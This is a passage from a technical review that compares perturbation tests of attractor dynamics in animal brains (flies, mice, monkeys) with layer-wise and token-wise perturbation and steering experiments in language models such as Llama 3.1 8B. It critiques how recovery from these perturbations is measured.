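Colours are a better test of continuity because hue has no natural steps. If the code is discrete, sensitivity would dip at common colour names such as "blue" and "green" and rise between them. If it is continuous, sensitivity should be about the same along the whole curve, and a point between blue and green should make the model describe a colour like teal. The researchers would also need to compare pushes of equal length along the curve and away from it, as with time of day.

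Character counts come close to meeting both requirements. Ordinary text produces every count, and Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks by changing the count represented in its activations. However, they inserted averages of real activations rather than points predicted by a curve, and the published experiments don't measure sensitivity between counts.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that would allow a direct comparison with the weekdays. They fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error in placing a line break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the shape matters, but the training may also have changed other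 things. The same kind of training on the circles for month arithmetic raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved circles into the original model raised it to just 37.3%.

A sweep along the count curve in an early layer of Llama would show whether the model is equally sensitive to changes at every point. Small dips in sensitivity at whole numbers would be harmless, since half a character has no meaning. A few broad dips would make steering harder. In Haiku, ten features cover the 150 counts. If later layers rounded each count to the nearest of ten values, an intervention could not reliably change the count by two or three characters.

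## Perturbation experiments on attractors in animal brains

Gupta and colleagues found that later layers of a language model largely undo a small push around the weekday ring. Neuroscientists look for similar corrections to test whether a brain circuit is an attractor. Recordings of ordinary activity aren't enough to determine this, so experimenters push the activity to a new state, stop pushing, and record where it goes.

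### What should happen after a push

In an idealised ring attractor of radius 1, the radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ of the activity obey

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{r-1}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 0.$$

Suppose the activity is at $(1, 0)$ and a push of $(0.3, 0.4)$ moves it to $(1.3, 0.4)$, where the radius is 1.36 and the angle is 17 degrees. The radius then shrinks back to 1, but the angle stays at 17 degrees. If the circuit were only copying an outside signal, the activity would return to $(1, 0)$.

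With two discrete attractors, a push either fades or switches the activity to the other stable state. For example, the rule $dx/dt = x - x^3$ has stable states at −1 and 1, with a tipping point at 0. From −1, a push of 0.9 has no lasting effect, while a push of 1.1 sends the activity to 1. Averaging over trials can hide this. If a push causes a switch in three trials out of ten, the average final state is −0.4, which looks like a small shift even though no trial ended there.

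In a feedforward circuit, each group of neurons excites the next. With three groups, a push to the first produces activity $(1,0,0)$, then $(0,1,0)$, then $(0,0,1)$, and then no activity. The effect moves along the chain without staying in the first group or returning to it, and ends after the last group.

### Moving the fly's compass bump

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) perturbed the activity of the compass neurons that Seelig and Jayaraman had recorded in fruit flies. Each fly flew on a tether and steered a bar on a surrounding screen. Its compass neurons contained one protein that glowed when they were active and another that excited them under stronger laser light, so the experimenters could record and stimulate the neurons at the same time.

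In 13 flies, the experimenters switched the bar off and stimulated one of eight places on the ring for about a second. As a new bump of activity grew there, the old one faded away. After the stimulation, the new bump settled at the height of a natural one, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. The circuit had corrected the change in the bump's height, which was a push off the attractor, but kept the change in its position, which was a push along the attractor.

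If these neurons had only been copying another circuit, the bump should have returned to its old position. Kim and colleagues conclude that the neurons are an important part of the ring attractor, though other cell types probably belong to it. They also rule out two simpler explanations. Neurons that each sustained their own activity would not explain why the bump drifted to neighbouring places. In a circuit where separate places competed, the bump should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away, but it moved gradually.

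The experimenters then stimulated two places at once. With enough power at the second place, they could always suppress the bump at the first, so the places must inhibit each other. To test how far this inhibition reaches, they measured the laser power needed to make the bump jump by 90 or 180 degrees. Both jumps needed similar power, which favours a model in which neurons excite their close neighbours and inhibit all others equally, over one with broad, cosine-shaped connections, which predicts that longer jumps need more power. The lack of a significant difference in ten flies is weak evidence on its own, but the input needed for a jump was also lower than the broad model predicts.

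These experiments test whether the compass can store a heading, not whether it can add up turns. In darkness, the bump rarely followed the turns of tethered flies, possibly because the tether kept them from getting normal feedback from their balancing organs.

### Two end points in mouse frontal cortex

In 2019, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found the all-or-none pattern in mice that had to remember during a delay which way to lick. Activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, part of the frontal cortex, moved towards a different end point for each direction. When the researchers used light to silence the area briefly during the delay, the activity usually recovered and reached the end point for the correct direction. Occasionally it went to the other end point, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. These errors show that a switch in the recorded activity also changed what the animal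 did.

When a brain area recovers from a perturbation, another area may have restored its activity, so recovery alone does not show where the attractor is. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) discusses an earlier experiment on mouse premotor cortex. Silencing a large area on one side left the difference between the two planned movements intact, but silencing both sides strongly disrupted it, even after the researchers accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two hemispheres are tightly coupled, so the unsilenced one could make up for the other. An experimenter who recorded only the silenced side might wrongly conclude that it had restored its own activity.

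Attractors and feedforward dynamics can also occur in the same circuit. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) fitted network models to activity in the same frontal area. In these models, a signal first grows along dimensions that amplify it temporarily, and the activity then settles into one of two attractors, one for each choice. If the real circuit works this way, a small push early in the delay could grow large enough to change the choice, while the same push near the end would fade.

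The area behaves differently again when mice have to time their licks. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025), silencing it for 0.6 seconds, including a gradual fade at the end, delayed the lick by an average of 0.47 seconds in 14 mice, as if a timer had paused and then resumed where it had stopped. Because the silencing was nearly complete, the firing of these neurons can't have been the only record of elapsed time. Stronger silencing would have been hard to interpret, since the neurons can fire in a burst when silencing ends and trigger a lick. This rebound grew from session to session, so the researchers used only the first two days of silencing.

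### Along a line in the hypothalamus, and off it

Nair and colleagues had inferred the line attractor in the hypothalamus of aggressive mice from a fitted model, without perturbing the neurons. A direct test is difficult because aiming a laser at individual neurons requires a fixed head, and a mouse with a fixed head can't fight. Vinograd and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the mouse watch other mice fight. In freely moving animals, they had found that about 70% of the neurons contributing to the line attractor were the same whether a mouse fought or watched.

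The researchers fitted the model while the mouse watched a fight, and then removed the other mice. The model had a slow dimension along the line and a faster one across it. For each dimension, they chose five neurons that contributed strongly and responded reliably to the laser. They excited the five together in two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart.

In eight mice, exciting the slow neurons moved the activity along the line. The activity decayed slowly after each pulse but was still above its starting level when the next one came, so the effects added up. They stopped adding up after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end. In seven mice, exciting the fast neurons moved the activity off the line, and it soon returned to about where it had been. When the researchers first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position, not to the original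 baseline. Exciting randomly chosen neurons outside both groups did not move the activity along the line or off it.

The accumulation is better evidence for an attractor than the return to the line. Exciting either group had little effect on the other, so activity would also return to the line if there were two separate groups of neurons, one that held its activity and one that lost it quickly. The evidence that a network holds the activity comes from neurons the laser did not target. Slow neurons more than 50 micrometres from any target also accumulated activity. Exciting one slow neuron often raised activity in other slow neurons, and 36% of these effects were stronger than the strongest effect of a slow neuron on a fast one.

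In mice with stronger connections between their slow neurons, activity decayed more slowly after the mice watched a fight ($r^2 = 0.87$, eight mice). Connection strength was unrelated to how quickly the activity rose during the fight. The speed of that rise may depend on input from other areas.

The connections may also make continuous attractors less fragile. In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks with ordinary fast synapses could not hold activity for long enough at the measured density of connections. Networks with slow chemical signals, lasting about 20 seconds, could hold it over a wide range of densities, so they needed less precise tuning. These simulations show only how the real circuit might work.

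The experiment is good evidence that the circuit can hold a value, but it doesn't show that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive, because neither kind of stimulation obviously changed the behaviour of the head-fixed mice.

### A large push that disappeared

O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, compare three accounts of how monkey motor cortex produces the activity for a reach:

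- In a reservoir network, activity in many dimensions influences what happens next, so almost any push should have long and complicated effects.
- In a path-following network, outside inputs impose the path, so every push should fade quickly.
- In a subspace-structured network, only activity within a small subspace influences what happens next, so a push has lasting effects only if it enters that subspace.

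Researchers used light to excite neurons at four sites in two macaques, for 200 milliseconds at various moments in a reaching task. The light shifted neural activity by more than the greatest distance between any two states on ordinary trials. Much of this shift was within the 16 to 18 dimensions that contained most of the natural variation. But the effect faded rapidly when the light went off, and the monkeys reached normally. The only change was that they started modestly later when the light was turned on in premotor cortex at the same moment as the signal to move.

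Rapid fading is evidence against a reservoir, but it was also a problem for the subspace account. A simple linear model fitted to ordinary trials predicted that the effect would fade much more slowly. O’Shea and colleagues explain the difference by the balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A network with one neuron of each kind shows the idea. Let $E$ and $I$ be their activities relative to baseline, and let both take the value $5(E - I)$ at the next step. Exciting the first neuron by 1 gives

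$$(1, 0) \;\to\; (5, 5) \;\to\; (0, 0).$$

The network amplifies the push sevenfold along the direction in which both neurons rise together. One step later, excitation and inhibition cancel, and the effect of the push disappears. Natural activity also varies strongly along this direction because of the amplification, but activity along it has no effect on what follows. The leading principal components, which researchers also use to choose subspaces in language models, therefore need not be the directions that determine later activity.

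The full model had 1,500 to 2,500 neurons, and the subspace that determined the task activity had one hundredth as many dimensions. A random push of length 1 has an expected length of only $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ within that subspace. The researchers fitted the model to trials without stimulation and then simulated the light. The simulated effect faded as rapidly as the effect in the recordings. The conclusion that the light mostly missed the subspace depends on this model, because the recordings alone show a large push in the dimensions where task activity varies.

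The path-following account also predicts the rapid fading, so the researchers stimulated two other macaques with electric current. The effects on neural activity lasted longer, which is evidence against path-following. In some sessions, mainly those with current in primary motor cortex, the stimulation visibly bent the path of the hand. The current also distorted the arrangement of the task states, whereas the light had shifted them all in parallel. Stronger distortion was associated with larger changes in the reach. An earlier conference abstract, *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states* (O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, 2022), had described this distortion as a contraction.

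### Patterns that monkeys can produce themselves

Stimulation forces a pattern on the brain, whereas a brain-computer interface lets experimenters find out which patterns an animal can produce. The interface records neurons in motor cortex and converts their activity $r$ into the velocity $v$ of a cursor by a formula such as $v = Dr$. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out that only the recorded neurons control the cursor, and that the experimenter knows exactly how their activity moves it. The experimenter can then change $D$ and see whether the animal regains control.

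Suppose the firing rates of two neurons, $r_1$ and $r_2$, always rise and fall together, and the cursor moves at velocity $r_1 + r_2$. If the experimenter changes the formula to $-(r_1 + r_2)$, the monkey can still use its familiar patterns in reverse. If the new formula is $r_1 - r_2$, one rate has to rise while the other falls, which never happens naturally.

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested both kinds of change in 2014, with many more neurons. Monkeys could usually learn a new formula within a session if they could control the cursor with patterns in the natural subspace, but they did much worse when they needed patterns outside it. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated network, where changes outside the manifold caused larger errors than changes within it.

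*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that recorded activity might occupy few dimensions just because laboratory tasks are simple. The monkey result suggests this is not the only reason, because if it were, the monkeys should have been able to leave the natural subspace when the task required it. But the manifold in the monkey experiment is a flat subspace, so the result does not show that the activity within it follows a curve or returns after a perturbation.

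In 2025, Emily Oby and colleagues tested whether monkeys could change the order of their motor cortex activity patterns. They showed the animals this activity through an interface and challenged them to produce a natural sequence in reverse. The monkeys could not, although they normally produced every state in the sequence. A full description of what the circuit can do must therefore include its limits on how one state follows another, as well as the set of natural states. Both experiments show what monkeys failed to learn in the training they received, and longer training might change the connections enough to allow more.

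### Why off-manifold pushes are hard to interpret

Jazayeri and Afraz compare the experimenter to a Martian who studies a clock and can move each of its atoms separately. Moving atoms at random would reveal little about how the clock works. Turning a whole cogwheel would reveal more, because its atoms keep their normal positions relative to one another. In a brain, this corresponds to moving activity from one natural pattern to another.

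If such an on-manifold push leaves behaviour unchanged, either the activity of these neurons does not drive the behaviour or other neurons have to change as well. If an off-manifold push has no effect, there are more possible explanations, because the neurons may well drive the behaviour but only through patterns they normally produce. Jazayeri and Afraz consider such null results "among the least informative". For example, the light stimulation in monkeys left the course of the reaches unchanged, but the electrical stimulation then showed that motor cortex does guide reaching.

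A change in behaviour can mislead too. When experimenters stimulated single receptor cells in people's eyes, some of them saw colours they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that scientists who had started with this experiment might have missed the basic principle that colour vision relies on three kinds of receptor.

However, on-manifold pushes are hard to make. A random push is very unlikely to stay within a low-dimensional set, and connections between neurons can redirect a carefully aimed one. A push can also put the brain as a whole in an unnatural state even when the stimulated neurons fire at natural levels. The five slow neurons in the hypothalamus fired at about the level they had reached while the mouse watched a fight, but the fight was over, so the brain's other activity would have been different.

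A perturbation can also be off-manifold in time. Moving the activity from the third state of a sequence straight to the tenth uses only natural states, but the tenth comes too early. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore treat time as an extra axis, with a separate manifold at each moment. Perturbations that are off-manifold in time can still be useful. When Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a region of the songbird brain, the song slowed but kept its overall form, which showed that HVC controls the song's speed.

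This objection is weaker when the question is whether a circuit is an attractor. The experimenter deliberately pushes the activity off the manifold and measures the activity itself, so a return to the manifold is the expected result if the circuit is an attractor, not a failure to find an effect. But passive decay, outside input or a copy in the other hemisphere can also cause a return. A lasting effect along the manifold is harder to explain without an attractor.

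### Telling the four cases apart

The table gives the predictions for a circuit that receives no new information after the push.

| What holds the code | Push along the manifold | Push off the manifold | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous attractor | Stays at the new position | Returns to the manifold, near the new position | Lasting effect grows gradually with the push |
| Discrete attractors | Small push returns; large push switches to another state | Returns to one of the same few states | Single trials show all-or-none switches |
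| Feedforward code | Passes through the circuit and disappears | May grow briefly, then disappears | Effect lasts only as long as the sequence |
| Inherited geometry | Returns to the value set by the input | Returns to the value set by the input | Changing the input moves the activity; a local push has no lasting effect |

Whether a circuit looks like a continuous attractor or a set of discrete ones can depend on when it is measured. In the earlier example of two neurons that inhibit each other with a strength of 1.01, activity off the line decays with a time constant of about 0.5, while activity along it drifts with a time constant of 100. At time 5, ten of the shorter time constants after a push, the part of the push off the line has disappeared, but a stored value has moved only about 5% farther from the middle, so the circuit looks like a continuous attractor. By time 500, the activity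 has reached one of the two ends, and the circuit looks like a pair of discrete attractors.

The fly experiments followed the bump for seconds, and the mouse experiments left 20 seconds between pulses, so either circuit could still have a series of shallow resting points that would show up only after a longer wait.

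## Tests for attractor dynamics in language models

Experimenters can perturb the activity in a fly's compass and watch for many seconds to see whether it returns to an attractor. In a language model, a perturbation passes through only the remaining layers before the model outputs a token, but it may also affect later tokens. A state could therefore return to an attractor across layers or across tokens, and each needs separate evidence.

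### Layers and tokens as time

The residual stream's step from one layer to the next,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),$$

resembles the update rule of a dynamical system. But an attractor needs a single rule that applies over and over, whereas the function $f_l$ is different in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B applies 32 different rules once each and then stops. Researchers can still test something weaker, which is whether a disturbed run and an undisturbed one come closer together over the remaining layers.

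Text generation is a true loop, because the model adds each sampled token to the text and runs again with the same weights. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path through the layers vertical and the path from token to token horizontal. Activations alone can't form a horizontal loop that runs indefinitely. Attention in each layer reads earlier positions' inputs to that layer, so a value moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this can happen at most 32 times. Information can return to the first layer only through a sampled token.

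Pushing one activation can change what later positions read through attention, and it can also change which token the model picks next. A changed token stays in the text, where the model can read it at every later step, so the effect of the push can last even if the network has no attractor.

### How growth imitates recovery

Fernando and Guitchounts found in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) that the last token's activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow larger from layer to layer. This growth can make a disturbed run appear to recover. Suppose an activation has length 10, and a perpendicular push of length 10 creates a second, disturbed run. Later layers then add the same vectors to both runs, until the undisturbed activation has length 100 in its original direction.

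| Measure | Just after the push | Some layers later |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the runs | 45° | 5.7° |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Length of disturbed run ÷ undisturbed run | 1.41 | 1.005 |
| Distance between the runs | 10 | 10 |
| Difference along the direction of the push | 10 | 10 |

The runs are exactly as far apart as before, although the first three measures suggest an almost complete recovery. Only the last two would show that no layer has corrected anything.

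Growth weakens the push's effect because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. Jaca and colleagues show that this normalisation divides a small disturbance by a number proportional to the stream's length. In the example, the later layers receive the push at a tenth of its original strength. But growth weakens pushes in all directions equally, while a continuous attractor would preserve a push along the manifold and cancel one off it.

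An activation may also recover from a push because of attention. The push changes one token position and leaves the others intact, so later layers may copy the original information back from them. The activation would then return because of input from elsewhere, as in a brain circuit that only follows an outside signal.

### Three recovery experiments across layers

Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery in Llama 3.1 8B by "teleporting" its activations. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the two leading principal components. Using a single prompt, they replaced the activation at one layer with each grid point in turn, which also set all the other components to their averages. Runs disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well. Runs disturbed at layer 0 often ended far from the undisturbed run, and those disturbed at layer 31 did even worse.

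Even the researchers' cautious term, "pseudo-attractor", may be too strong. They did not control for the growth of activations across layers. If they used the same grid at every layer, each replacement was a much larger disturbance at layer 0, where activations are small, than at layer 23. At layer 31, the model had almost no layers left in which to recover. The experiment also varied only two of 4,096 dimensions.

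Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a measure that growth can't distort in this way. They added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" or "recursion" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the tokens of one sentence. In later layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed runs returned towards 1, which growth could explain. But they also tracked the absolute difference along the injected vector $v$,

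$$\frac{(h_{\text{disturbed}} - h_{\text{undisturbed}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

and it decayed roughly exponentially. Growth alone would have left it unchanged, so later layers must have added something that opposed the push.

However, this measure covers only one direction, and the paper's main experiments suggest that some of the difference between the runs moved into others. Hahami and colleagues told the model that one of ten sentences contained an "injected thought" and asked which one. When they injected the vector at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, they decoded a provisional answer after each layer. It was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. So information about the push was reaching the answer over the same layers in which the push faded along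 its original direction. A feedforward code would pass the effect on to other dimensions and token positions in this way.

Guda (2026), *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports the most precise recovery. Guda set aside the direction of the token the model was about to predict and, from the remaining directions, took the few along which activations differed most across prompts. In ten instruction-tuned models, Guda rotated the activation's component in this subspace once, by 102 degrees on average, about an eighth of the way through the layers.

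By the second-to-last layer, the component was 0.19 to 1.72 degrees from its undisturbed direction in seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In the other three models, the angle was 1.76 to 4.70 degrees. With more varied prompts, the angle reached about 30 degrees in one of them.

These angles could shrink because later layers correct the rotation or because the component grows along its original direction, and the angles alone don't distinguish the two. Suppose the component has length 1 before the rotation, and later layers add the same vector to both runs along its original direction. For the angle to fall from 102 degrees to 1.72 without any correction, the undisturbed component would have to grow to about 34 times its initial length, and to reach 0.19 degrees, about 300 times. Reporting the component's length alongside the angle would show how much growth contributed.

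Later layers may also have recomputed the component from the rest of the activation, which the rotation left intact. When Guda instead scrambled the rest at the same depth, keeping its length the same, the effect on the next-token probabilities was about 50 times as large. Scrambling was a much bigger disturbance than the rotation, so the two effects aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that later layers don't return the residual stream to its original path after every disturbance.

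### Saddles and surviving directions

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, looked for attractors among the directions an activation can have. If we treat the layers as continuous time and write the activation as a length $r$ times a direction $u$, an update $F$ turns the direction at the rate

$$\dot u = \frac{1}{r}\big(F - (u\cdot F)\,u\big).$$

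Only the part of $F$ at right angles to $u$ turns the activation, and the same update turns a longer activation more slowly.

A critical direction is one that the update doesn't turn. It is an attractor if all nearby directions return to it and a saddle if some return and others move away. Mudarisov and colleagues searched for critical directions in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Of the 111 they found, 91 were saddles, 11 repelled all nearby directions and nine were attractors. A second analysis found 116 saddles and eight attractors among 140 critical directions.

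These counts describe a simplified system with a single token, attention reduced to a linear map, and a rule that never changes. They are evidence against the idea that the MLPs mainly create stable end points, but they don't rule out widespread absorption. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, one unstable direction is enough to make a saddle, and pushes in nearly all the other directions could still fade. The nine attractors are also not continuous, since each is an isolated direction.

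A push can also appear to vanish because later layers barely respond to its direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated how each layer responds to a very small push and multiplied these responses together across all the layers. The result amplifies different directions by different factors $\sigma_i$, which they summarise as an effective number of directions:

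$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this number was 6.7 out of 4,096. For OLMo 3 7B, it fell from 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training produces much of the narrowing. If only seven directions mattered, a random push would typically have about $\sqrt{7/4096}$, or 4%, of its length within them. The same explanation applies to the light stimulation in monkey motor cortex, where a large push mostly missed the dimensions that determined later activity.

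The effective number only compares directions with one another, so a low value doesn't show that any push shrinks. If one direction out of a hundred grew a hundredfold and the other 99 kept their size, the effective number would be 1.1. The calculation also treats each token separately, so it omits anything attention brings in from other positions.

Jaca and colleagues measured the absolute size of a disturbance at each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Tiny disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini showed the same pattern. Growth of the residual stream can't explain the late shrinking, because the measure is absolute. But the runs came closer together only after moving apart, whereas a simple attractor would pull them together from the start.

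### Wrong answers that are hard to correct

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that wrong answers behave like attractors as a model generates text. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 of the prompts produced both right and wrong answers, each at least twice. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital. Akarlar then copied an activation near the start of generation from a wrong run into a right one, or the other way round, with 24 trials per layer.

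At the most effective layer, the wrong activation made a right answer wrong in 87.5% of trials, while the right activation corrected a wrong answer in at most 33.3%. The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers have a basin, a region of states that lead to them, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

But the study has no matching baseline for right answers that patching made wrong. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without patching, 10.4% of the answers were right. If a patch disrupts a run so much that the model in effect starts a new continuation, a right run would become wrong about 90% of the time, and a wrong run would become right about 10% of the time. This asymmetry would be even larger than the one the study found, without any attractor. Copying activations between two right runs would show how much damage the disruption itself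 causes.

The correction rates are also noisy. The same patch at the same layer (20) and step corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of wrong answers in three parts of the study. Patching four steps in a row corrected eight runs out of 24, compared with three for a single step. This fits the idea that a sustained intervention works better than a brief one, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

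In preliminary experiments, Akarlar removed a direction associated with wrong answers, and the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. An attractor could explain this, but so could the model's own output, because once the model has written "Yangon", later activations can recover the answer from that word.

### Sudden divergence between runs

In a chaotic system, the distance $d$ between two nearly identical states initially grows exponentially:

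$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Jaca and colleagues looked for this from token to token. They added tiny random disturbances to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and had the model always choose its most probable next token. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs produced identical tokens for a while, and their activations sometimes became more similar. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. Exponential curves generally fitted the distances between runs poorly.

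The researchers describe these results as signatures of chaos, which is fair as long as the term doesn't imply smooth exponential growth. Choosing the top token turns continuous scores into a discrete choice, so a tiny disturbance can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks. The early convergence is only weak evidence for an attractor, because both runs were receiving the same new tokens and the researchers measured distance by cosine similarity.

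They also limited how many preceding tokens the model could attend to. With windows of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the window filled with new tokens that were the same across runs before the disturbance could change any of them. With longer windows, the disturbed prompt stayed within reach and the runs eventually diverged. The disturbance had lasted because the model kept attending to it, which doesn't require an attractor.

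Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found a similar dependence on memory at the scale of whole texts. Kaplanski had gpt-4o-mini repeatedly continue its own output for 30 steps, inserted extra text partway through, then grouped similar outputs into clusters and checked which cluster each run ended in. About 40 inserted tokens were enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. However, two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, and even 400 inserted tokens raised this rate by only 32 percentage points.

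Whether an insertion had a lasting effect depended on how much text the loop kept. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, about half did, and between 75% and 80% did after a 1,500-token insertion. The "basins" in this experiment are clusters of similar texts, and their apparent stability depends partly on the loop's text limit, which is set outside the model.

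### What absorption means for steering

When a push has little effect, the remedy depends on whether the cause is an attractor, growth of the residual stream or a poorly aimed vector. If the stream has grown, the vector needs to be longer too. A vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 100. Hahami and colleagues used the same range of strengths at every layer, and the model could not locate injections made at about layer 11 or later. They attribute this to the smaller number of remaining layers and to active recovery, but the later pushes were probably also weaker relative to the stream.

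An early push gives the model more layers in which to use the new value, but also more in which to undo the change. A late push may come after attention has already copied the variable elsewhere, as happened with release dates in Llama 2-7b. Finding the best layer therefore requires testing several, with the strength of the push set relative to the norm of the residual stream at each.

Repeating an intervention can help when the effect of a single one fades. Guda's single rotation at an early layer had little effect on next-token probabilities. When Guda applied a fixed rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the layers, 64% of outputs changed starting with the first token. Rotating a random subspace of the same size had a weaker effect. The repeated rotation was also applied at a later layer and covered more dimensions than the single rotation, so repetition may explain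 only part of the difference.

A steering vector can fail to change a model's answer even when the model encodes the variable. The vector may have pointed in the wrong direction, been too weak or been added too late, or the model may have recovered the old value from another token. Patching in an activation from a prompt with the new value helps separate these possibilities. If the patch changes the answer and the steering vector doesn't, the activation contains relevant information that the vector failed to change. If both fail, the researcher still has to try other layers and positions.

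### No identified continuous attractor

None of these studies shows a continuous attractor holding an identified variable in a language model. Hahami and colleagues pushed along directions for known concepts but didn't test whether a model preserves a range of intermediate values. Guda's subspace doesn't correspond to a single variable, and Akarlar's two classes of answer would at most suggest discrete attractors. The weekday ring is the closest case with a known variable, but the later layers largely round a push to the nearest day, which also suggests discrete states.

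Character counts would be a better candidate because they have many values in a natural order. A researcher could push the count's representation along its curve in one run and away from the curve in another, using the same distance and the same early layer. Measuring absolute distances in later layers would then show whether only the push away from the curve fades. The researcher would have to refit the curve at each layer because its position in the residual stream can change.

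Showing the same thing across tokens is harder, because the model can often recompute the old value from the text. A fly in the dark has to maintain its heading through its own neural activity, but a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it may have little need for an attractor to store a value.
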